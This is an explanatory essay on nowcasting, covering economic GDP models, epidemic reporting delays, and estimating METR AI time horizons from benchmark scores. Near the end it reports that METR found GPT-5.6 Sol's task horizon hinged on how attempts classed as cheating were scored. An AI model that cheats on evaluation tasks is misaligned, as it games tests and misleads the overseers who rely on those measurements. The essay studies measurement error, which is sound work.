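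The New York Fed relaunched its nowcast on 8 September 2023 and has published it weekly since (New York Fed, 2023). The main fix lets the typical size of a surprise change over time. The model can also treat a single surprise as an outlier, multiplying its expected size by a factor of two to five. In the earlier example, tripling the typical size of the survey's error would raise its error variance from 3 to 27. The survey's weight would fall from 0.25 to about 0.036, and the estimate would rise only to about 2.04%.

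This protects the nowcast from one odd series. When many related series differ sharply from the model's forecasts at the same time, the model raises its estimate of the common factor's volatility and gives the new data more weight. If the variance of the estimate in the example rose from 1 to 9, the same survey would get a weight of 0.75. Some adjustment like this is necessary, because a model that treated every extreme figure as noise would have missed the recession.

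Almuzara and colleagues ran the repaired model retrospectively on the second quarter of 2020. The estimate began at 1.4% and fell to −16.4% by mid-April, after two manufacturing surveys. When April's employment figures came out in early May, it dropped to −143.1%. No economy can shrink at an annual rate of more than 100%, but the model's linear equations allow it. The final estimate was about −36.6%. The BEA's first figure was −32.9%, later revised to −31.4%.

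The estimate had the right direction, and its final error of under four points was small for a collapse of that size. But the stated uncertainty was far too low when the estimate was least reliable. By the end of the quarter, the band that should contain the official figure 68% of the time was only 2.8 points wide. If it was centred on the estimate, it ran from about −38% to −35%, and the official figure was more than two points outside it. Even after the model's re-estimation in April, the band was at most 6.5 points wide.

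The special pandemic factor helps the model account for the 2020 data without distorting its estimates for other years. For the next shock, the model will have to rely on its changing volatilities and outlier adjustments. In the reconstruction, re-estimation accounted for 19% of the movement in the model's estimates in 2021–2022, three times the share in the years before the pandemic.

### Gold bars and GDPNow

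On 28 February 2025, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter fell from growth of 2.3% to a contraction of 1.5%. Most of the fall came from an early report on January's foreign trade, which showed a huge rise in imports. Much of that rise was gold, according to the Atlanta Fed's own account of the episode (Pendered, 2025, *GDPNow*). Owners were moving bullion from foreign vaults into American ones because they expected tariffs. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, which accounted for 60% of the increase in the goods trade deficit.

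The BEA's figures for spending and investment include foreign goods, so it subtracts imports to count only what the country produced. An imported gold bar that only moves from one vault to another never appears in spending or investment, so subtracting it would wrongly lower GDP. The BEA therefore leaves out gold held as a financial asset, as The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, pointed out when it criticised GDPNow's choice of data. The monthly trade report that GDPNow used included this gold. In most months the difference was too small to matter, and a rise in imports meant that Americans were buying more foreign goods. In January 2025 the rise was mostly gold, but the model still treated it as purchases of foreign goods.

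The error was hard to spot even for Patrick Higgins, who built the model. In *The Switch*, Higgins (2025) explains that the line for gold in the main trade report barely moved because statisticians had classified the bars as "finished metal shapes". The early report did not show that category separately and included the bars in a broad total for industrial supplies and materials. The bank could confirm what had happened only when the full report came out on 6 March.

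Much of the gold went from London to Switzerland, where refiners recast it into bars that the New York market accepts. Swiss customs data provided earlier evidence of this trade, showing gold exports to the United States of $17.2 billion in January 2025, compared with less than $0.4 billion in each of the first two months of 2024. Such data often come out a week or more before the early American report, but Higgins decided not to add them to the model because they did not come from a US government source.

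He calculated the possible error from average gold imports of $29.1 billion a month in January and February. If imports stayed at that level in March, they would be $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's average, or about $266 billion at an annual rate, enough to take 3.6 points off measured growth. The actual effect on GDPNow in April was a little more than half as large, because the model's forecast for gold imports in March was lower and its trade forecast was not based entirely on the monthly figures.

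The Atlanta Fed normally does not change GDPNow's code during a quarter, so that the quarter's estimates stay comparable. It had made only one exception before, in 2020. In March 2025 it added a version that excluded gold and published both until the end of April, so readers could see the correction and still follow the original estimates. The final estimates were −2.7% for the standard version and −1.5% for the adjusted one. The first official figure was −0.3%, so gold explains half of the standard version's 2.4-point error.

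The remaining 1.2 points had other causes. On 24 April the adjusted version was at −0.4%, almost exactly right. Five days later, the last trade report before the official release lowered it to −1.5%. Higgins had noted a possible weakness in the inventory data a week earlier. Unsold imports should add to inventories, which would offset the imports, but the monthly data leave out industries that hold more than a fifth of the total stock.

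He also compared both versions with manufacturing output, an independent measure that usually moves with the production of goods in GDP. The standard nowcast was well below the range that covers 95% of past quarters, while the adjusted one was just inside it. This kind of check can show that a nowcast has moved further than other evidence supports, but it can't identify the faulty series. An estimate of AI capability would need a similar check if, for example, a benchmark's answers leaked and scores rose without a gain in ability.

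On 30 April 2025 the gold-adjusted version became the standard model. The bank also stopped using the early report's figure for industrial supplies, because it could not separate out the gold. This loses some real information about trade each month but protects against another distortion. If the bank had kept the old version and the gold shipments had stopped, the fall in imports would have made its estimate of GDP growth too high.

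The repair dealt with gold, but GDPNow was still exposed to other changes in trade data. On 8 January 2026, new releases doubled its estimate for the previous quarter from 2.7% to 5.4%, mostly because of net exports. Three weeks later, another trade report lowered it to 4.2%. GDPNow's final estimate was 3.0%, and the BEA's first figure was 1.4%. New York's model would probably have swung less, because trade accounted for only 4 to 7% of its movement in the reconstruction. But its error for the contraction of early 2022 was three times as large as GDPNow's.

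## How epidemiologists estimate current infections

GDPNow and the New York Fed's model infer economic output from many related indicators. Epidemiologists often have a direct count of the number they want, such as how many people fell ill on Tuesday, but the count takes days or weeks to complete. Someone who falls ill may wait before seeing a doctor, the laboratory needs time to test the sample, and the result may pass through several health offices. The time between an event and its appearance in the data is called the reporting delay.

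Because of this delay, the newest days on a graph of cases by day of illness are missing the most reports, so the graph nearly always drops at its right-hand end, even when an epidemic is growing. Most health agencies either publish the incomplete figures or leave the newest days off the graph, according to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Publishing them can mislead readers, and leaving them out removes the days readers care about most. Some agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the UK Health Security Agency, now correct some of their figures instead. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) traces these correction methods to insurance, where a company has to estimate the cost of accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed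 for yet.

### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists arrange the reports in a table with a row for each day of onset, when symptoms began, and a column for each reporting delay. In this invented example, it is Friday evening and every case is reported within three days of onset.

| Day of onset | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Reported so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
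| Monday | 21 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 70 | 70 |
| Tuesday | 24 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| Wednesday | 27 | 27 | 18 | – | 72 | 90 |
| Thursday | 30 | 30 | – | – | 60 | 100 |
| Friday | 33 | – | – | – | 33 | 110 |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle, because the newest rows get shorter step by step. Going by the reports so far, illness peaked on Tuesday and has since fallen by more than half. But the complete rows for Monday and Tuesday show that 30% of cases arrive on the day of onset, 30% the next day and 20% on each of the following two days. By Friday evening, 60% of Thursday's cases should therefore be in, and the estimate of Thursday's total is

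$$\frac{60}{0.60} = 100$$

The same correction for the other days gives a series that grows by ten cases a day.

Real counts are less regular, so an agency would use many more rows. Johnson and colleagues test a method that also uses incomplete rows, which helps it detect recent changes in the delay. It compares the counts at each pair of successive delays, using every row that has both, and fills in the empty cells from left to right.

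The estimate of 100 has some sampling noise, because the number of Thursday's cases that happen to arrive by Friday varies by chance. If the true total is 100 and each case independently has a 60% chance of being in, the standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6} \approx 8$$

For Friday, with only 30% of cases in, it is about 16.

A wrong estimate of the delay can cause a larger error than sampling does. If the laboratories have fallen behind and only half of Thursday's cases have been reported, the same 60 reports mean that about 120 people fell ill. The estimate is 20 too low, or about two and a half times the sampling error. Larger counts don't fix this. With 6,000 reports, the sampling error would shrink to less than 1% of the estimate, but the wrong delay would still make the estimate 2,000 cases too low. The delay before users discover an AI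 model's best uses is even harder to estimate, because there are few complete rows of data.

### Changing delays in Bavaria

In Bavaria's first wave of COVID-19, the average time from first symptoms to a report at the local health office rose from 5.4 days in the second week of March 2020 to 8.9 days a month later (Günther, Bender and colleagues, *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, 2020). Some of that rise may come from grouping the cases by the week of the report. When an epidemic stops growing, a larger share of each week's reports are for people who fell ill a while ago, even if every office works as fast as before.

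Their model allows the delay between first symptoms and report to change every two weeks and to vary with the day of the week. More than half of the records had no date for the first symptoms, so the team first estimated the missing dates from the patient's age and the date of the report. Using data up to early April, the team estimated that new illnesses levelled off around 20 March and then began to fall. Daily reports were still rising fast after 20 March, so anyone relying on them would have thought the outbreak was still growing. Fuller data from July agreed closely with the model's estimates.

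Günther and colleagues also tested the model on simulated data in which they varied the delay over time. When the model assumed a constant delay, its 95% intervals contained the true number of new illnesses only 53% of the time. When it allowed the delay to change every two weeks, they contained the true number 95% of the time, and the typical error fell by more than half. On real Bavarian data from March to June, the intervals from the better versions of the model contained the true number 82% to 90% of the time, evidently because real delays were less regular than the simulated ones.

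A change in the last few days is the hardest to interpret. If few reports have arrived for yesterday, either fewer people fell ill or the offices are reporting more slowly, and epidemiologists can't tell which from the triangle until later reports come in.

### Using last week's epidemic

The simple correction treats each day separately, although this week's infections come largely from last week's. McGough and colleagues built that link into a method they call NobBS, which they tested on dengue in Puerto Rico and flu-like illness in the United States. The dengue version is

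$$n_{t,d} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{t,d}), \qquad \log\lambda_{t,d} = \alpha_t + \log\beta_d, \qquad \alpha_t \sim N(\alpha_{t-1}, \sigma^2)$$

Here *n* is the number of cases from week *t* that are reported *d* weeks later, and *λ* is its expected value. The share of cases with that delay is *β*. The latent variable *α* is the logarithm of the week's expected total. It equals the previous week's value plus a random step whose typical size depends on *σ*. As with the Kalman filter, the result is a compromise between the earlier estimate and the new reports.

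Only about 4% of dengue cases were reported in the week of onset. Puerto Rico averaged 48 cases a week, so the model typically had to estimate a week's total from about two reports. Over 989 weeks, its 95% intervals contained the final count 87% of the time, and its relative root-mean-square error was 60%. For flu-like illness, 82% of cases were reported in the first week, and the relative error was 7%.

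The flu results also show why the intervals need checking as well as the estimates. McGough and colleagues compared NobBS with an older method, an ancestor of the Bavarian model. They ran the older method without its option for changing delays. Its error was slightly smaller than that of NobBS, at 6%, but its 95% intervals were so narrow that they missed the final count in all 170 weeks. The NobBS intervals contained the final count every week, so they were too wide for 95% intervals.

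NobBS greatly overestimated dengue cases in two weeks when early reports jumped, one in August 1998 and one in August 2010. In each, the number of first-week reports rose by 16 or 17, after typically changing by about two a week over the previous ten weeks. With 4% of cases reported in the first week, 16 extra reports imply 400 extra cases. The model's link to earlier weeks only partly reduced the effect of the jump, and its estimates for both weeks were corrected a week later.

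Using only recent data can help a model follow such changes, but it can also increase the error. With five weeks of history instead of two years, NobBS often estimated the delay more accurately, but its estimates of the epidemic's normal week-to-week change became so unstable that the relative error grew twelvefold. Windows of 12 weeks or more worked about equally well. The best window depends on the disease and the reporting system. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* (2021) reports that the same method did better there with two weeks of daily data than with three, in a period when the median delay was two days.

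### Eight methods in real time

These evaluations mostly reran a method on old data, so the forecasters didn't face the surprises of live work. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports a live test of eight methods, which independent teams ran every day from November 2021 to April 2022. The researchers registered the scoring method in advance. The official statistic counted each hospital patient on the day of their positive test, which could be long before they went to hospital. On the day itself, the count included 50 to 60% of its eventual total. After two weeks it included about 85%, and small corrections continued for more than 70 days.

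Germany had tied its restrictions to this statistic, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 patients per 100,000 people over seven days. It used the first, uncorrected figure to decide whether a threshold had been crossed. That figure was more than 75% complete in Bremen and less than 50% complete in Saxony, so a first figure of 3 would have meant a final rate below 4 in Bremen and above 6, the next threshold, in Saxony. Anyone who sets a capability threshold for AI models also has to choose whether to compare it with the first measurement or with a corrected estimate.

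Most of the methods removed about 80% of the error in the uncorrected figures, and the best removed about 90%. For the most recent days, the average of all eight methods was more accurate than any single one. But nearly all the teams gave intervals that were too narrow. Most ignored delays longer than about 40 days, so their estimates for earlier weeks were slightly too low. The two methods with the most realistic intervals based them on the errors in their own past nowcasts instead of deriving them from the model's assumptions.

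Several events broke the models' assumptions in ways no team had allowed for. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony reported later than usual, and most nowcasts for the state were too low. The organisers knew about the disruption and put a warning on their website. Late reporting over the Easter weekend had a similar effect nationally. The best method, which used the number of positive tests to predict how many people would go to hospital, overestimated that number in January 2022 because the new Omicron variant caused milder illness and a smaller share of infected people needed hospital care.

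Johnson and colleagues later applied their simple method to the same German data, and its 95% intervals contained the final count 96% of the time. Their target was easier, though, because it included only reports that arrived within 40 days. They also found that a delay learned from one group can be wrong for another. Hospital reports for children under five arrived faster than average, so when the method used the national delay for this group, it overestimated the number of late reports and its error score more than doubled.

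### Clinics, sewage and random samples

The reporting triangle corrects for late reports but not for infected people who never see a doctor or take a test. If those people were always the same share of the infected, the estimated trend would still be right, but the share changes with testing rules, public alarm and the severity of the disease. Epidemiologists therefore compare case counts with other kinds of data.

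Sentinel surveillance relies on a panel of clinics, sometimes a small one, that report regularly so that an agency can follow changes without counting every patient. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes a network of about 4,000 healthcare providers who reported more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season. Each week they report what share of visits was for a fever with a cough or sore throat. Other infections can cause these symptoms, and the share can rise because fewer people visit for other reasons. CDC also warns that the data may over-represent some parts of the population. If these biases stay about the same from week to week, the data can still show when flu is rising, but not how many people are infected.

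Sewage contains virus from infected people whether or not they have symptoms or take a test. In *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* (2022), Morvan, Lo Jacomo and colleagues used samples from treatment works serving 31% of the population. The amount of viral RNA in a sample also depends on rain, industrial waste and conditions in the pipes, so they trained a model to adjust for these. Changes in virus levels appeared in sewage four to five days before they appeared in clinical test results.

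Morvan and colleagues report, with 95% confidence, that the model's estimates were within 1.1% of those from a national survey. If they mean percentage points, as their other error figures suggest, the margin is wide, because the average local infection rate in roughly the same period was only 0.55%, according to *The utility of wastewater surveillance for monitoring SARS-CoV-2 prevalence* (Mills, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues, 2024).

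The Office for National Statistics ran the comparison survey, taking swabs from people in randomly chosen private households. Because the office chose whom to test, the result did not depend on who felt ill enough to seek a test. It paid people to take part and adjusted for groups that were less likely to agree. These methods removed most of the bias, but not all of it. For example, the survey missed people in care homes, who don't live in private households.

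Random samples need many participants when an infection is rare. If 1% of the population is infected, a survey of 10,000 people has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is good enough for a national figure. But the same survey would include only about 32 people in each of England's 309 local authorities, and most of those groups would have no infected people. Sewage testing can provide the local detail more cheaply, provided that researchers have used a survey to work out how the amount of virus in the water relates to the number of infections.

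The relationship between viral RNA in sewage and the number of people infected can change. Suppose a survey finds 2% of people infected in a month when the sewage contains 100 units of viral RNA. If a new variant halves the amount each person sheds, 100 units will later mean that 4% are infected, but a model using the old relationship will still estimate 2%. Mills and colleagues found this kind of change in England. Until May 2021, the correlation between sewage and survey results across local areas was 0.62. It fell to 0.28 over the next seven months, as more people were vaccinated and the Delta variant spread. During the Omicron wave, infected people shed less virus into the sewage than before. After about three months without new survey data, a model correctly identified whether infections were rising or falling in only 52% of cases, little better than guessing. With new survey data each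 round, it was right in 76%, but it still largely failed to detect the start of the wave because its latest survey data came from before Omicron.

Mills and colleagues conclude that sewage data can fill the gaps between surveys for up to about a month. It can also reduce the number of places a survey has to cover. With survey data from only 40% of local areas in each round, their model correctly identified the direction of change in the remaining areas 84% of the time, compared with 87% when it had data from 90% of areas. The strength of the link between sewage and infection varies by area. *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance* (2024) reports a positive correlation in 260 of 307 local areas, with generally weaker correlations in the North West than in the East of England. A survey that left out whole regions could therefore miss important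 differences.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2009, Google researchers tried to avoid reporting delays altogether by publishing a model that estimated flu activity in the United States from Google searches. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* (2020) recounts that the model was meant to provide estimates during the two weeks that official clinic figures took to appear. The model, Google Flu Trends, seemed accurate at first, and Google extended it to 29 countries. But at the height of the flu season in early 2013, its estimate was more than 140% too high.

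The model had been overestimating flu since well before that winter. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues compared its estimates with the CDC clinic figures it was meant to predict. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

Part of the problem was how Google built the model. Its engineers tested 50 million search terms to find the ones that best matched just 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms, such as those about high-school basketball, matched only because they were popular in winter, and the engineers removed these by hand. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season. Google revised the model that year, and the revised version later gave estimates that were too high.

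Lazer and colleagues accept that frightening news coverage, which many people blamed, may have contributed to the errors in the winter of 2012–13 by leading healthy people to search for flu. But it can't explain two years of errors, and they suspect changes to the search engine. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone who looked up flu might then click on a suggested search for treatments, and the extra search would raise the model's estimate of illness. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the terms the model used. An AI company that estimated a model's abilities from its users' behavior would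 have the same problem each time it redesigned its product.

Google could have corrected much of the error without knowing the cause. The errors persisted from one week to the next, so a recent error was useful for predicting the current one. If the model had estimated 4% of doctor visits for a week in which the official figure turned out to be 2%, halving this week's estimate would have been a reasonable first step. But Google's engineers decided not to feed earlier CDC reports into the model, as Lazer and colleagues note in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014). Official figures that were three weeks old estimated current flu better than the model did. Google discontinued the model in August 2015, according to *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance* (2016).

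The searches did contain useful information. Lazer and colleagues combined Google Flu Trends estimates with delayed CDC figures, the model's recent errors and the usual seasonal pattern. The combined estimates had about half the average error of Google Flu Trends alone, and a quarter less than projections from the CDC figures and seasonal pattern without search data.

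## Predicting METR's time horizons from benchmark scores

Developers usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model, but METR's time horizon for the model may follow weeks later or never. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and METR added them to its page on 20 February. Before then, a forecaster used the published scores to estimate both horizons and posted the estimates on an online forum. The estimates could then be checked against METR's figures, which is rare for a nowcast of AI capability.

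### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Developers report different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one can require more ability than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this with a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

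$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *σ* is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose every slope is 1 and benchmark A has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on A, so its ability is 1, because *σ*(1) = 0.73. Model Z scores 88% on A, so its ability is 2. Z also scores 50% on benchmark B, so B's difficulty must be 2. Model Y has been tested only on B, where it scores 73%, so its ability is one unit above B's difficulty, or 3. X and Y were never tested on the same benchmark, but Z's scores on both benchmarks link them and place Y two units above X. The formula also predicts that Y would score 95% on A.

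Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the public scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The Epoch AI index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores.

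A single number can summarise a model only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories. That is high enough for a common scale, but some models do better or worse on particular benchmarks than their overall ability predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

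### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of METR's horizon. They used about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested the line on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.85). Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted horizons less accurately than assuming the same horizon for every model. According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched.

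The index and METR's time horizons show broadly similar progress for the field as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is one doubling every 4.3 months. METR found a doubling every 4.3 months for models since 2023, and every 2.9 months for those since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on both measures, and that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted the data best.

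A good fit across several years can still give poor estimates for single models. The horizons in such a comparison run from minutes to hours. If they typically lie two doublings from the average, a line with an R² of 0.92 leaves a typical error of

$$2 \times \sqrt{1-0.92} \approx 0.57 \text{ doublings}$$

or a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI's own nowcast in December 2025 had an R² of 0.92. It estimated 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, according to a news summary by Mordi. METR's first figures for them on its enlarged test suite were about 4.0, 6.6 and 5.3 hours. The model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one.

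METR's change of suite explains some of this, because it raised the horizons of several recent models, including GPT-5's by 55%. But Opus 4.5 had already reached 4.8 hours on the old suite, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate.

### The February 2026 nowcast

The forecaster refitted the index with ten benchmarks of difficult reasoning or agent work. Four of them (SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.0) were added because some recent models had few other scores. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on the refitted ability scores, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the stronger ones. The line came very close to the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but this was a weak test because both models had been used to fit the line.

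Opus 4.6 had scores on four of the benchmarks and GPT-5.3-Codex on three. The only one they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63% with the same scaffold. But Opus had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the refitted index, so the regression gave it a much longer horizon than Codex.

The forecaster had also asked Twitter followers, whose guesses averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. The regression gave a similar estimate for Codex but a far higher one for Opus. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and so settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

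Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February with many benchmark scores. When the forecaster added them the next day, Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, and the regression estimated Gemini's time horizon at 11 hours. METR published its Gemini result on 15 April, almost eight weeks after the model's release.

| Model | Nowcast (hours) | METR's first figure | METR's corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
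| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | – | 6.4 |

The nowcasts for Opus and Codex are the forecaster's personal guesses, while Gemini's comes directly from the regression. METR corrected its method in March, before it measured Gemini. Compared with the corrected figures, the guess for Opus was too low by a factor of 1.4, the guess for Codex was too high by the same factor, and the estimate for Gemini was too high by a factor of 1.7.

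The forecast of 8.7 hours for Opus was well inside METR's first interval, which ran from about 6 to 98 hours. The forecast was less accurate about how the models compared. It put Opus and Codex almost level, but METR's estimated horizon for Opus was twice as long. METR's ratio between the two should be somewhat more reliable than either figure alone, because both models took the same tasks.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

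Anthropic had published a score for Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but not on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI released Codex almost immediately after Opus, and the forecaster thought OpenAI might have picked benchmarks it expected to win on.

Even accurately reported scores give too high an estimate if a developer publishes only the best ones. Suppose a model's true index value is 155, and six benchmarks each imply a value that is typically off by three points in either direction. If the developer publishes all six, the errors tend to cancel. If it publishes the best three, they will average about 157.1. At five points per doubling, the extra 2.1 points lengthen the predicted horizon by a third.

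Economists' nowcasting models can ignore a missing figure because it is usually just late, for reasons that have little to do with the economy, but a developer may leave out a benchmark score because it was low. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores however well a model did. Those results take time, so a nowcast in the first days after a release depends most on which scores the developer chose to publish.

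Selective publication doesn't explain the February errors very well. The forecaster lowered the estimate for Opus to account for it, and the result was too low. Google's list of scores looked the most complete and included a relatively weak score on GDPval-AA, yet the forecaster overestimated Gemini the most. The forecaster had noticed that the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 18.5% below its fitted value. Applying the same discount to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have lowered its estimate to 9.0 hours, which was still 40% too high.

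More scores would not have fixed the ranking either. In later data from Epoch AI, GPT-5.3-Codex has 156.2 points, Opus 4.6 has 155.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 154.6, differences well within the margins of error. Taken at face value, the gap between the first two implies that Codex's horizon should be almost a fifth longer than Opus's, but METR found it was half as long. The index now includes METR's horizons among its 59 benchmarks, which should bring the two measures closer together and makes any later agreement between them weaker evidence that the index can predict horizons.

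### New results, old benchmarks and a small sample

Gemini's scores changed the estimates for Opus and Codex, although nobody had retested either model. Gemini's high score on ARC-AGI-2 lowered that benchmark's estimated difficulty, so Opus's strong result on it counted for less. The estimated difficulty of SWE-Bench Pro rose, which raised the estimate for Codex.

Suppose we add a new model, W, to the earlier example, and it scores 88% on benchmark A and 73% on B. W's scores imply that B's difficulty is 1, while Z's implied 2. The difficulty that best fits both is about 1.5, so the estimated ability of Y, which has taken only B, falls from 3 to about 2.5.

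Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve and give little information about where its middle is. The index may therefore overrate the first model to get a high score until others catch up, which is also the period when people most want a nowcast of that model.

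Eight models are also very few for a regression. Suppose the regression's typical error was only 25% and a new model was two standard deviations more capable than the average of the eight. The standard formula, ignoring the extra weight on stronger models, then gives a 95% prediction interval that extends by a factor of two in each direction. For an estimate of 11 hours, the interval would run from about 5.5 to 22 hours, which includes Gemini's measured 6.4. With so little data, one should expect errors about as large as the forecaster's, even if every benchmark score had been representative.

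### Uncertainty in METR's own figures

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had lengthened recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. Its software had penalized steep success curves, which METR says made every fitted curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon is overestimated. Removing the penalty reduced Opus's horizon from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

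Even with the corrected method, better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had kept the curve's slope gentle, and without them it could fall more steeply.

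A handful of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and with only the private tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all of the difference for Opus 4.6 came from a few public AI research tasks in which the agent has to optimise a result. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

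Measured against the private-task figure, the forecaster's estimate of 8.7 hours would have been about a fifth too high instead of more than a quarter too low, and Opus would have led Codex by much less than a factor of two. Much of the apparent failure to rank the two models is therefore due to a specialised strength of Opus, which a general index can't predict well.

METR is also unsure how long its tasks take. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. METR notes that people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. METR has probably overestimated the length of many tasks at the top of the range, which would make the strongest models' horizons too long.

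To see how much this matters, METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to a suite without errors. This reduced the figure for Opus to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR warns against relying on that number. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Because horizon estimates are this uncertain, a forecast that is 40% off for a single model is weak evidence against the forecasting method.

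### Nowcasts of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol

In April 2026, people tried the same approach on Claude Mythos Preview. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used 14 reasoning models, got an R² of 0.977 and estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. The consultant had to read the values off a plot in Anthropic's reports. This model fit past data even better, with an R² above 0.99, but its estimate was 40.3 hours, about 2.5 times Donahue's.

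METR could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview probably had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's test suite had too few longer tasks. The consultant had anticipated this and also predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR could still measure that horizon, and got 3.1 hours. The consultant predicted a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7, but METR had no measurement of that model.

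METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

The index offers a rough check on that range. Sol has 161.1 points, 4.8 more than GPT-5.3-Codex and 6.1 more than Opus 4.6. At five points per doubling, Sol's horizon would be about 11 hours if calculated from Codex's corrected horizon and about 28 hours if calculated from Opus's. Both estimates are much closer to the lower end of the range than to 270 hours. The check is not independent, because the index may include METR's result for Sol, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on other benchmarks too.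 But a nowcast that is off by a factor of two can still be useful when the disputed measurements differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Gains after a model's release

The index estimates how capable a model was when people ran the benchmarks, and Epoch AI plots that estimate at the model's release date. If a new scaffold doubles an old model's time horizon, the model's index value stays the same until someone reruns the benchmarks with that scaffold and Epoch AI adds the results to its database.

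Rerunning a single benchmark with the new scaffold would have little effect on the predicted horizon. Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark, so a better result would replace the old one. But if rerunning ten equally informative benchmarks would raise the index by five points and double the predicted horizon, rerunning only one would raise the index by roughly half a point and the horizon by about 7%. The higher value would also appear at the old release date, with no record of when the improvement happened.

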